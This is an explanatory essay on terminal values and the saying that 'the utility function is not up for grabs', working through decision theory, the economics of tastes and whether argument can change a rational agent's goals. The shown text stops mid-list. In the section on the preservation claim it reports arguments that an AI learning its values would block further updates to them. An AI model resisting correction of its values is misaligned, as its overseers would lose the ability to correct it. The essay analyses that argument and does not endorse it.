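# Terminal values and the claim that the utility function is not up for grabs

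## What are terminal values, and what does "the utility function is not up for grabs" claim?

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants only because of what it expects to follow. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses between acts based on what it wants and believes. Most people who take the bus to work do not care about the ride itself and would skip it if the office closed, but someone who wants a friend to recover from an illness usually wants that whether or not anything else comes of it. Terminal values are also called intrinsic values, final ends and final goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the term "final goals".

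Models of rational choice represent an agent's terminal values by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, have a saying that the utility function "is not up for grabs". Roughly, they mean that rationality is skill and consistency in getting what one wants, and that it does not determine what one should want. People use the saying to support several claims, some much more ambitious than others. One of the most ambitious is that no argument could ever persuade a rational agent that somebody else's goals are worth pursuing for their own sake. The central question here is whether that is true.

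### The penicillin example

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped much of LessWrong's vocabulary, set out the distinction with a medical case. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, imagines someone whose sister has pneumonia and who must decide whether to give her penicillin. His model of the decision has four parts:

- the outcomes: the sister lives, or the sister dies;
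- the acts: give penicillin, or withhold it;
- the utility function: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- the probability of each outcome given each act: with penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, without it 0.3.

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the act. The agent calculates it for both acts and picks the one with the higher expected utility.

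Give penicillin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Withhold it: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

So the agent gives the penicillin. Now suppose a test shows that the sister is allergic, and her chance of surviving with the drug falls to 0.1. The expected utility of giving it falls to 0.1, while that of withholding it stays at 0.3, so the agent now withholds it. The agent wants the sister to live as much as before, and only its belief about the drug's effect has changed. Yudkowsky makes the same point with an agent who comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia: once the utility function is fixed, the drug's instrumental value depends on beliefs about its effects.

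The choice also reverses if we keep the original chances but swap the utilities, so that the agent is an heir who wants the sister dead. Giving penicillin then scores 0.1 and withholding it scores 0.7. An onlooker who sees only that the agent withheld the drug cannot tell the heir from the loving sibling who has read the allergy test. This matters for any claim about persuasion, because a person who acts differently after hearing an argument may have changed only a belief about means.

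Yudkowsky first tried defining terminal values as those that are desirable without regard to further consequences, but he immediately saw a problem. He would not save the sister if doing so would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, and under this definition that would make her life a mere means, which common sense rejects. The model avoids this problem by treating an outcome as a complete description of how things turn out, as far as the agent cares. "She recovers and the Earth survives" and "she recovers and the Earth does not" are then two outcomes with two utilities, and neither has further consequences to consider. The same approach helps with ordinary goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she plans to burn it, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Assigning a utility to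 the wood itself would mix what she wants with what she plans to do.

Instrumental values disappear from this model because acts lead directly to outcomes. To bring instrumental values back, the modeller adds the chain of causes between acts and outcomes. An agent who wants C can then notice that B usually leads to C and look for ways to bring about B. Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as a shortcut in planning, to be dropped wherever B stops leading to C. For example, a person who wants chocolate may want to get into the car, but not by ripping the door off with a steam shovel, because that wouldn't help them get the chocolate.

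How well these ideas fit people is uncertain. According to the AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value*, nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones, and human values are often contradictory and change over a lifetime. Yudkowsky thinks that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief, although most people hold the first because of the second. He also thinks that opponents in such disputes often share the terminal value but disagree about the facts, and that each side then wrongly concludes that the other is wicked. But he thinks some disputes, such as those about female circumcision, are not really about how best to achieve a shared value.

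### Why utility and expected utility are different types

Utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility belongs to acts, but they are easy to confuse because both are real numbers. Yudkowsky separates them using types, an idea from programming. Many programming languages give each quantity a type and reject a program that uses one type where another is required. He gives utility and expected utility different types, with no conversion from expected utility to utility.

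He uses this against a philosopher who holds that everyone is selfish. The philosopher says that a mother who claims to care about her son really wants the happiness of believing that he is well. But suppose she dies pushing him out of a truck's path, so she won't be around to enjoy any belief about him. The philosopher answers that she must still have valued that choice above the others, or she would not have made it.

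The reply switches from a claim about outcomes to a claim about acts. The philosopher first claimed that the mother's utility function depends only on her own states of mind. After the counterexample, he claimed instead that pushing her son clear had the highest expected utility for her. Every choice by an agent who fits the model has the highest expected utility for that agent, whether the agent is saintly or selfish, so the second claim cannot support the first. The mother has to imagine her son alive in order to aim at his being alive, but that doesn't mean she is aiming at the imagining.

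The type distinction stops the egoist from making the selfish theory true by definition, but it does not refute the theory altogether. A more careful egoist could talk only about outcomes and say that the mother preferred death to decades of grief, so her choice was still about her own state of mind. One could check this claim, for instance by asking whether she would still jump if a drug could spare her the grief.

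The distinction between an act's expected utility and the utility of its outcome also matters for persuasion. If a neighbour pays someone to help build a model railway, helping has a high expected utility for that person, but the finished railway may have no utility for them. Cases in which helping was the best available act are therefore not enough to show that people can take up each other's goals as terminal values.

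### Where the saying comes from

The phrase predates the wiki page that records it and appears in Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), in a complaint about decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. The dominant theory recommended taking both boxes, and its followers got a thousand dollars. Yudkowsky's view was that an agent may drop any rule of reasoning that loses, and that only the aim of winning, by the agent's own standard, is fixed.

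Yudkowsky used the saying in response to a different puzzle. The philosopher Vann McGee had argued that agents must have bounded utility functions, with a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. Otherwise, a bookmaker could offer them an infinite series of bets that are each attractive but together guarantee a loss (a "Dutch book"). Yudkowsky answered that he loves life without any upper limit. For any finite number of years N, he would prefer a gamble with an 80% chance of living forever and a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex of years to an 80.0001% chance of living N years. He inferred that his utility function is unbounded. This does not follow, because a bounded function that assigns 2 to living forever and less than 1 to every finite life produces the same preference. But his main point does not depend on that inference. If a rule of choice gets an agent with such values into trouble,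 he wrote, "Toss out the losing ritual; don't change the definition of winning."

So the saying began as advice to theorists about which of two conflicting things to revise, not as a claim about whether one person could persuade another to support a cause.

LessWrong's wiki page *The utility function is not up for grabs* now describes the constraints of decision theory as an aid to winning that leaves open what counts as a win, adding that "Rationality in and of itself cannot constrain what you want". It makes exceptions for people who are mistaken about what they want and for wants that are inconsistent. LessWrong member Zack M. Davis created the page in October 2009, and its revision history shows that his first version made an exception only for logically contradictory wants. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, added the exception for mistakes, noting in his edit that a belief about one's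 goals can be wrong even when it makes sense in itself.

Inconsistency is the easier exception to define. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. But McGee could still argue that an agent whom a bookmaker can ruin has shown the inconsistency that the exception covers, in which case the rule would not apply to the original example Yudkowsky used to illustrate it.

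Mistakes about one's own values are harder to deal with. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on working out what people would want if they knew more, describes a man who believes he wants green shoes outlawed out of the goodness of his heart. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear them, and he would change his mind. The entry also imagines someone who gives up on revenge after a long talk about what it does to civilisations over time. This case is less clear, because perhaps he wanted revenge only as a means to order, or perhaps he still wants it for its own sake but now sees that it sacrifices too much of something else. The talk may also have ended the wanting itself. The exception for mistakes becomes too broad if it covers every case of this last kind, because any change of terminal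 values could then be described as the discovery of what the person "actually" wanted all along, and no change could count against the saying.

In January 2012, a reader called DanielLC objected on the discussion page, which LessWrong preserves, that the saying was backwards. DanielLC argued that, given a prior (the probabilities one starts from before seeing the evidence), the evidence determines the probabilities one should hold afterwards, but people can have their own utility functions, so the utility function *is* up for grabs. Nesov replied the next day that a utility function is like a prior and one cannot change it, because "it's part of the problem statement".

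The two were probably answering different questions. DanielLC's point was that no rule of rationality dictates which utility function to have, while Nesov's was that an agent may not change its function partway through a decision. One can accept both claims, and the exchange shows how easily a short phrase can be read as making either. The next section considers how far the comparison with priors helps.

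### Four claims under one saying

It helps to separate four.

Nesov was making the modelling claim that a decision problem takes the utility function as given. You cannot work out whether to give the penicillin until you have assigned utilities to the sister living and dying, and changing those utilities creates a different problem.

The criticism claim is that no consistent set of terminal values is irrational. The usual test case is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. According to the claim, this goal may be disastrous for everyone, but it is not irrational. The idea is old, and most of its history involves David Hume. It is easy to confuse with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. That thesis is about which minds are possible, so one could accept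 it and still think that some possible minds, however intelligent, have irrational goals.

The preservation claim is that a rational agent will not choose to change its terminal values, except in special cases. Suppose the loving sibling is offered a pill that would make them completely indifferent to their sister's fate. After taking it, they might decide about the penicillin by tossing a coin, which would cut her chance of living from 0.9 to 0.6, so the pill is a bad idea by the sibling's current values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, extends this reasoning to AI systems that learn their values, and writes that most values would lead the agent to block further updates to them. Others make the claim without the "most". *Problems with Robin Hanson’s Quillette Article On AI*, a reply to an economist sceptical of AI doom, holds that an AI which gains control over its own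 values will not change them.

The persuasion claim is that no argument can persuade a rational agent that another's goals are worth pursuing for their own sake. Persuasion here means coming to value something for its own sake by assessing reasons, rather than through payment, threats, conditioning or rewiring. A railway builder who considered the neighbour's reasons and came to want the railway finished, with or without pay, would be a counterexample. The hired builder is not, because he builds it for the pay.

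People who use the saying often slide from the first of these claims towards the last, but each step needs its own argument. For example, the fact that a model takes utilities as given does not show that they are beyond criticism. The penicillin model takes the survival chances as given too, yet a sibling who still believed in the 0.9 after reading the allergy test would be irrational. Utilities may differ from probabilities in this respect, but that needs further argument.

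The criticism claim also doesn't imply the preservation claim. Suppose that neither caring about the sister nor being indifferent to her is irrational. Whether to switch from one to the other is still a practical question, and the answer depends on the consequences of switching. If a doctor could guarantee the sister's recovery on condition that the sibling took the indifference pill, her chance of recovery would rise from 0.9 to 1, and a sibling who cared only about her recovery would take the pill. The preservation claim depends on the premise that agents judge a change by the values they have beforehand, and on the expectation that changing those values will usually make them harder to satisfy.

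The last step also fails because the preservation claim is about what an agent would choose, and people do not normally choose to find an argument convincing. Someone who fears that a charismatic preacher's sermon would convert them might stay away to preserve their values, which makes sense only if the sermon might work. So an agent could guard its values carefully and still be open to persuasion by an argument it failed to avoid.

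There may be a more direct argument from the criticism claim to the persuasion claim. Suppose the only way to argue someone into a new terminal value is to show that their present set is irrational, and that no consistent set is ever irrational. Then no argument could give a consistent agent a new terminal value. The first assumption is the weak point, because reasons might show that a new goal is worth adopting without showing any fault in the old ones, much as a person can come to love a second piece of music without having been wrong about the first.

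## Why do models of rational choice take the utility function as given?

Models of rational choice take the utility function as given because modellers build it from preferences that the agent already has. An agent with different preferences gets a different function, and the construction doesn't determine which preferences to start with. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) set out conditions under which the construction works. Their theorem is still the usual reason for thinking that numbers can represent what an agent wants.

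### Building a utility function

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a known probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. The preferences must satisfy four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states roughly as follows:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
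- Transitivity: an agent who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent who finds A at least as good as B still does so when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

An agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

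Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. We can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, because the scale is ours to choose. We then look for the chance of A (with C otherwise) that the agent finds exactly as good as B for sure. If the answer is 0.7, then

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

This function predicts choices we never asked about. A 50% chance of B, otherwise C, has an expected utility of 0.35, while a 40% chance of A, otherwise C, has 0.4. The agent must prefer the second lottery or break one of the axioms.

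The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, which can be changed just as a temperature can be converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 20 gives 30, 27 and 20, which represent the same preferences. So no outcome has an absolute utility, and two people with the same function over A, B and C may differ enormously in how much they care, since A might be wonderful for one of them and only the least bad option for the other. Someone deciding whether to adopt another person's goal therefore cannot learn from that person's utility function alone how much the goal matters.

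We needed only one question for three outcomes, but real applications are messier. LaValle (2020), in *Constructing a utility function*, warns that proving a function exists does not provide a systematic way to find it. Designers mostly work by trial and error, checking each attempt against the preferences it should represent. So the function a model takes as given is often a guess the modeller has revised several times.

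The axioms constrain the pattern of an agent's preferences but not their content. A could be a world without malaria, B a world with half as much malaria as now, and C the world as it is. Or A could be a million paperclips, B half a million, and C none. An agent could satisfy the axioms equally well in either case.

The axioms leave some room for criticizing what people want. Many people think that no chance of death, however small, would be worth taking for $10, which conflicts with continuity. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, at a tiny risk of being run over. Someone who notices this inconsistency has a reason to change one of the two attitudes, but the axioms do not settle which one.

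The axioms also apply to preferences that an agent holds at one time. Someone who prefers A to C on Monday and C to A on Tuesday has two rankings, each of which may satisfy all four axioms and have its own utility function. Whether a bookmaker could exploit the change depends on further premises about how choices at different times fit together. The theorem therefore supports the modelling claim but is not evidence for or against the preservation claim.

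### Values that move when no utility has changed

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assign utilities to outcomes and expected utilities to lotteries. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in 1965 that puts everything on one scale. In his theory, an act, an event and an outcome are all propositions, and every proposition has a desirability. This is the average value of the different ways in which the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true:

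Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Here the pᵢ are the different ways p could be true. When specified in full detail, they are possible worlds, each a complete account of how things might be.

Suppose the proposition that the neighbour finishes the model railway is true in just two possible worlds. In one, the village children play with the railway for years, and in the other it gathers dust. If an onlooker values these worlds at 10 and 0 and thinks them equally likely, the proposition has a desirability of 5. The onlooker then learns that the local school wants to arrange visits, and so raises the probability of the better world to 0.9. The proposition's desirability rises to 9, although the value of each world stays the same.

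Jeffrey's theory gives every proposition the same kind of number, so the distinction between utility and expected utility, which Yudkowsky used against the egoist, disappears. If anything stays fixed in the theory, it has to be the values of whole worlds. The desirability of nearly everything people argue about, such as a law or a charity, *should* change with the evidence. To detect a change in terminal values, one would therefore have to compare worlds that differ only in the thing at issue, for instance by asking whether the onlooker would want the railway finished even if nobody would ever see it.

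### How far the comparison with priors goes

Vladimir Nesov defended the LessWrong saying by comparing a utility function to a prior. The comparison is fair in several ways. A decision problem needs both as inputs, and consistency alone determines neither. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences are consistent and cover a wide enough range of acts, one can work out both a probability function and a utility function from them.

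The difference appears when evidence comes in. Suppose that either 80% or 20% of the children in the village like model trains. Ann is 90% confident of the higher figure and Ben is 10% confident. They ask ten children picked at random, and eight say they like trains. Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by 4 and each no divides them by 4, so the survey multiplies the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096. Ann's confidence rises to 99.997% and Ben's to 99.8%, so they now almost agree.

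This doesn't always happen. Ben would never have changed his estimate if he had started with a probability of exactly zero, and the two might have ended up further apart if he had believed that the children were lying. But people who give each possibility some chance, and who agree on how likely the evidence would be under each one, tend to converge as the evidence accumulates.

Nothing similar happens to utilities. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same beliefs but opposite wishes. Ann values the world with children at the railway at 10 and the world without them at 0, while Ben, who likes quiet, values the first at 0 and the second at 10. When both think the chance of visits is 0.5, both give the finished railway a desirability of 5. When they learn about the school's plans and both move to 0.9, the shared evidence makes their valuations diverge, with Ann's rising to 9 and Ben's falling to 1.

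One might object to the comparison that people are supposed to move on from their priors, so if utilities are like priors, people should move on from those too. A good reply for Nesov is that learning derives new probabilities from a prior without revising the prior itself. In the same way, the values of possible worlds could stay fixed while the desirabilities of railways and laws change. This is coherent, but it describes how an agent with fixed values would respond to evidence and gives no reason to think that real agents have fixed values.

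Bayesian theory includes a rule for changing probabilities, called conditionalisation. After learning that something is true, a person adopts the probabilities they previously held on the supposition that it was true. Expected utility theory has no corresponding rule for the utilities of worlds, but it was never meant to supply one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a minimal account of rationality that sets aside questions about which desires are appropriate. A defender of the persuasion claim therefore cannot infer from the theory's lack of a rule that no such rule could exist.

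### Why economists hold tastes fixed

Economists already took wants as given before von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem. Lionel Robbins (1932) defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means to pursue their ends, and concluded that the field is "entirely neutral between ends". Laera (2025) notes in *Value neutrality and the question of ends in teleological economic definitions* that Robbins's definition did much to establish value neutrality in mainstream economics.

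Robbins accepts that ends can change. He imagines a preacher like Savonarola, the friar who denounced luxury in fifteenth-century Florence, visiting a community devoted to sensual pleasure and turning its members into ascetics. The rent of vineyards falls and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises, but the same economic analysis explains prices before and after. Economists treat the conversion itself as a fact from outside their subject. Robbins includes persuasion, along with contingency and blind force, among the causes of political change that economists cannot forecast.

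He takes a harder line on disputes about ends. If two people disagree about the morality of charging interest, he writes, "there is no room for argument". He imagines a committee of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. It would probably never agree on the ethics of usury, but it might agree on the effects of regulating interest rates, "with Lenin perhaps dissenting". He reasons that we can learn from observation how the price of pork responds to supply, but not whether it is wrong to value pork.

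If Robbins is right about this, science cannot settle what the committee should value. But one member might still be able to give another a reason to change his mind. In Robbins's example, Savonarola changed the ends of an entire community, although Robbins leaves open whether he did it with reasons or with fear.

George Stigler and Gary Becker, two Chicago economists, had a different motive for holding tastes fixed. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) begins with what they call the traditional view, that tastes are "the unchallengeable axioms of a man's behavior" and that persuasion cannot change an adult's bad ones. This is very close to the persuasion claim, but they do not defend it. They propose that economists assume tastes are stable over time and similar between people, and look for differences in prices and incomes whenever behaviour differs. They think economists who attribute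 a change in behaviour to a change in tastes have usually given up on explaining it.

Their main example is music. The more good music people hear, the more they tend to want, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker assume that people want "music appreciation", which they produce from their own time and skill, and that listening builds the skill. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of listening costs $20 in lost wages. A beginner who gets one unit of appreciation from the hour pays $20 for it, while a practised listener who gets two pays $10 for each. The practised listener consumes more because the price has fallen, and has the same tastes as before.

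Heroin works the other way round in their model. Using it reduces the user's later capacity for euphoria, so each unit of euphoria becomes more expensive. People take more heroin over time only if their demand for euphoria hardly responds to this rising cost. A tax on heroin should therefore have little effect on how much addicts use, while a tax on a beneficial habit should reduce that habit considerably. Stigler and Becker want economists to judge the assumption of stable tastes by whether predictions like these are useful.

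Economists who study endogenous preferences object that a good theory should explain wants instead of starting from them, because tastes are partly a product of the economy. People acquire them from their upbringing, their work and what they have consumed before. Stigler and Becker quote a version of this view from the sociologist Herbert Blumer, who wrote that tastes are "a product of experience". *What preferences do you want?*, an article from the American Institute for Economic Research, adds that people sometimes try to acquire the preferences they want to have. It also says that fixed preferences are only a modelling assumption, and that nobody really claims they are accurate. That goes too far, because Stigler and Becker call their thesis "an assertion about the world".

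Whether we treat tastes as changing or stable affects how we judge policies. Suppose a school replaces football with music lessons, and pupils who would have preferred football end up loving music. If their tastes have changed, the lessons were a waste by their old tastes and a success by their new ones, and an economist has to decide which to count. If the pupils have only gained a skill, the economist can use the same tastes to judge the lessons throughout. Assuming stable tastes is therefore convenient for economists, though this is not evidence that tastes are stable.

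Stigler and Becker's evidence is also weaker for present purposes than it looks. They keep tastes stable by describing them very generally, as tastes for appreciation, euphoria or social distinction, and they concede that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. The question of whether music can become a terminal value is about that kind of difference. People with the same general tastes also need not share any goals. In their model of fashion, everyone wants distinction, but one person's gain is largely another's loss.

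### Two readings of utility

The claim that an agent's utility function is fixed can mean two different things, depending on what one takes a utility function to be.

The utility function may be only a summary of the agent's preferences. On this reading, the modeller gives A a higher utility than C because the agent prefers A, and the higher utility is not the agent's reason for preferring it. Wikipedia's *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem* (2010) notes that the theorem shows only that the function exists, not that the agent consciously wants to maximise it. Some economists go further and treat preferences as only patterns of choice. Completeness then holds automatically, because people always choose something.

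Alternatively, utility may measure something real inside the agent that helps to produce its choices. A clear example is a chess program that scores positions with a stored formula and picks moves by their scores. Most philosophers think of preferences roughly this way, as judgements that explain choices. Completeness is then much less obvious, since someone may have no settled view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to live to sixty.

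Humans probably don't have anything like the chess program's formula. *Utility Functions*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki by Lauren (often wrong), Multicore and colleagues, says that human drives are not coherent enough for one, and that even people with a strong interest in the idea struggle to work out their own utility functions. It adds that a utility function may usefully describe an intelligent system that does not store one.

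If utility is a summary of an agent's preferences, a fixed utility function just means that those preferences are the same at two times. When a sermon changes someone's preferences, a new function describes them, and there is no deeper function that the sermon left unchanged. If utility is an inner state, whether it is fixed depends on how the agent works. The chess program's formula stays the same from game to game while its preferred moves change with every position. A programmer can confirm this by reading the code, but nobody can yet do the same for a person.

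On the summary reading, there may not even be a fact about whether an argument changed someone's beliefs or their values. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem for Jeffrey's theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same preferences can fit more than one combination of probabilities and desirabilities. For example, one agent might think three worlds equally likely and value them at 10, 5 and 0. Another might give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and value them at 6⅔, 5 and 0. In Jeffrey's theory, these two agents have the same preferences.

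| Proposition | Desirability for the first agent | Desirability for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best world | 10 | 6.7 |
| Best or middle | 7.5 | 6 |
| Middle world | 5 | 5 |
| Best or worst | 5 | 5 |
| Any of the three | 5 | 5 |
| Middle or worst | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Worst world | 0 | 0 |

The two agents rank all seven propositions in the same order, although they disagree about both the odds and the values, so someone who had only these rankings could not tell the agents apart. An experimenter could do so by offering them lotteries with known odds, or perhaps just by asking how likely they think each world is.

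### Making any behaviour fit

A modeller who is free to choose what counts as an outcome can find a utility function for any behaviour at all. A puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows how this begins. One of a hundred tickets will win, and people choose between two options:

- $2,400 whichever ticket wins;
- $2,500 on 33 of the tickets, $2,400 on another 66 and nothing on the last.

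Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many of the same people take the $2,500. The second choice differs from the first only in that 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under both options now pay nothing under both. The independence axiom therefore rules out this pair of choices, and no utility function over amounts of money fits them.

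The combination does fit if getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 counts as a different outcome from just getting nothing. That seems reasonable, since the first involves regret. But the same method can also make the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A fit, by treating "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" as different outcomes. In the extreme case, the modeller assigns a utility of 1 to the exact course of life that the agent follows and 0 to every other. A banker who hears a sermon and becomes a monk then has a single utility function that never changes, and it favours being a banker before the sermon and a monk afterwards.

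Some decision theorists have responded by limiting which differences between outcomes count, either by balancing a description's fit against its simplicity or by asking which differences it is reasonable to care about. Others accept that any behaviour fits expected utility theory, and treat the theory as a way of organising facts about an agent's beliefs and desires, not as a test the agent could fail.

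How outcomes are described affects what would count as a counterexample to the persuasion claim. Suppose that on Monday a builder would not give up $1 to see his neighbour's railway finished. On Tuesday, after thinking over the neighbour's reasons but learning nothing new about the railway's effects, he would give up $100. If outcomes include only the state of the railway and the builder's money, no single utility function fits both days, and the neighbour has persuaded him. If outcomes also include whether he has heard the reasons, a single function fits, in which a finished railway is worth $100 to him once he has heard them and nothing before. Someone who relies on the second description can deny that persuasion ever happens, but only because no behaviour could count against the denial. The persuasion claim is testable only if its defenders leave the conversation out of the outcomes, and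 then a builder like this one would refute it.

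## Can an argument make a rational agent adopt another's goals?

Suppose an agent has a fixed utility function, maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by conditionalisation. It can learn any number of facts from an argument but cannot gain a new terminal value from one, and the proof is only a few lines long. It is much less clear that every rational agent has to be like this.

### What a message can change

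Suppose the agent hears a message m, which could be a single remark or a month of debate. It then chooses the act a with the highest expected utility given that message:

EU(a | m) = Σ P(o | a, m) × u(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The message can change the probabilities but not u(o), so it can change the agent's choice only by changing how likely the agent thinks the outcomes are.

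Consider two agents, one that values only paperclips and one that values only stamps. Each agent's utility is the number of tonnes produced of the thing it values. Each can pay for one of two factories. The north factory would make 10 tonnes of paperclips and 2 of stamps, and the south factory would make 3 tonnes of paperclips and 8 of stamps. Each factory has a 0.5 chance of passing its safety inspection and will make nothing if it fails. The agents agree about all of this.

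| | North factory | South factory |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility for the paperclip agent | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Expected utility for the stamp agent | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |

The paperclip agent pays for the north factory and the stamp agent for the south. They have no factual disagreement to discuss.

The stamp agent might give a speech about the history of stamps, the skill of their engravers and the pleasure they give collectors. Even if the paperclip agent believes every word, its expected utilities stay at 5 and 1.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each outcome by P(m | o, a) / P(m | a), which is how much more likely the message is if that outcome is coming. The stamp agent would have given the same speech whichever factory was going to pass its inspection, so this factor is 1.

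Now suppose the stamp agent produces a surveyor's report that the north factory stands on an old mine, which cuts its chance of passing to 0.1. For the paperclip agent, the north factory is now worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it pays for the south factory instead. It does this for the 3 tonnes of paperclips and has not adopted the goal of making stamps, though an onlooker might think so. It would switch back if somebody filled in the mine.

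The result would be different if the agent's utility function gave weight to whatever is truly worth having and the agent was unsure what that is. An argument about stamps could then matter a great deal, though the agent would be learning about its values rather than replacing them.

### Does agreement on the facts help?

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two agents must assign the same probability to an event if they start from the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities for it. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on. The theorem applies only to beliefs, so agents who satisfy it can still have different goals. The paperclip and stamp agents, for example, already agree on the probability of every outcome but still choose different factories.

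In the comments on Chris Hallquist's LessWrong essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013), one commenter noted that Aumann's agreement theorem has no counterpart for agents with different utility functions, and asked why we should expect all rational agents to share a prior while each has its own utilities. The question is fair, because Aumann assumes the shared prior and does not derive it. If we also assumed that the agents gave complete outcomes the same utilities, similar reasoning would show that they could not knowingly disagree about a factory's expected utility. Shared evidence does tend to bring agents' beliefs closer together, but not their utilities, though Aumann's theorem does not establish this.

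### An agent built differently

No message can change u in this formula because the formula defines u so that it does not depend on the message. One can just as easily describe an agent whose utility function depends on the arguments it has considered.

Suppose a paperclip agent of this sort thinks over the case for stamps and comes to value a tonne of stamps at w, while a tonne of paperclips is still worth 1. With both factories back at a 0.5 chance of passing, the expected utilities are:

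North: 0.5 × (10 + 2w)

South: 0.5 × (3 + 8w)

The agent will choose the south factory if w is greater than 7/6. If w is exactly 1, it cares as much about stamps as about paperclips but still chooses the north factory, by 6 to 5.5. Its terminal values have then changed without affecting its choice, unlike in the case of the surveyor's report, which changed only the choice and not those values. One could detect the conversion by offering the agent two factories that make equal numbers of paperclips, only one of which also makes stamps. The original agent would be indifferent between them.

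An agent that adopts new terminal goals during a conversation can have one consistent ranking of outcomes before it and another afterwards, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms permit. So the formal argument proves only that an agent with a fixed utility function can't be argued into adopting another's terminal goals. Anyone who wants to extend this conclusion to all rational agents has to show that agents whose utility functions change are irrational.

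### Minds that reject any given argument

People on LessWrong often support the persuasion claim with a different argument, about the variety of possible minds. Its main source is Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), which argues against the idea that programmers need not give an AI good values because any sufficiently advanced mind would discover the right ones for itself.

The essay begins with a count he had introduced a day earlier in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). Minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less have about 2 to the trillionth power possible specifications, a number with some 300 billion digits. A claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false. So for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, there is probably some possible mind that doesn't accept it.

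The number of possible minds supports the claim that some mind would reject any given argument less than it seems to. There are infinitely many even numbers greater than two, yet none is prime, because being even and greater than two rules out being prime. Similarly, if understanding a certain argument ruled out rejecting it, no mind would do both, however many minds there were. Yudkowsky leaves some room for this, since he expects to find a mind with almost any property only if the property is logically consistent.

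Yudkowsky's better argument describes how to build a mind that rejects a given argument. Suppose that a mind accepts an argument at time T, and that a transistor inside it registers this by outputting +3 volts. We could build an almost identical system in which, at time T, a little gray man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and sets the output to −3 volts, so the system does not accept the argument. This is physically possible. For an argument to convince every possible mind, a little blue woman who was not built into the system would have to appear from nowhere and strangle him. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" and depends instead on the minds that process them.

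He thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that reviews the program and rejects it if it seems wrong. In his view, no such ghost exists: "The code is not given to the AI; the code is the AI." Programmers could write an AI that reviews its own code, but they would have written the code for that review too.

A commenter called Roko thought it would be a very big mistake to build a utility maximiser, because such an agent never changes its utility function and so can never change its mind about an ethical question. Roko preferred to give an AI a lot of information about what people think is right and let it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would run while the AI made that judgement, and where that code would come from. Roko replied that some code would certainly be running, but that if anyone could write it down today,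 the AI would not be smarter than a human.

Neither of them needed a ghost, and Roko's reply does not explain how to build the AI. But Yudkowsky asks where an AI's openness to moral argument would come from, which doesn't show that an AI could not be open to it. He even allows that some arguments might convince every neurologically intact human.

### The tortoise and the rock

Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Created Already In Motion* (2008), is about what a mind needs before any argument can work on it. It starts from Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a dialogue about a step in Euclid. Achilles and the Tortoise consider three statements:

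- A: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other;
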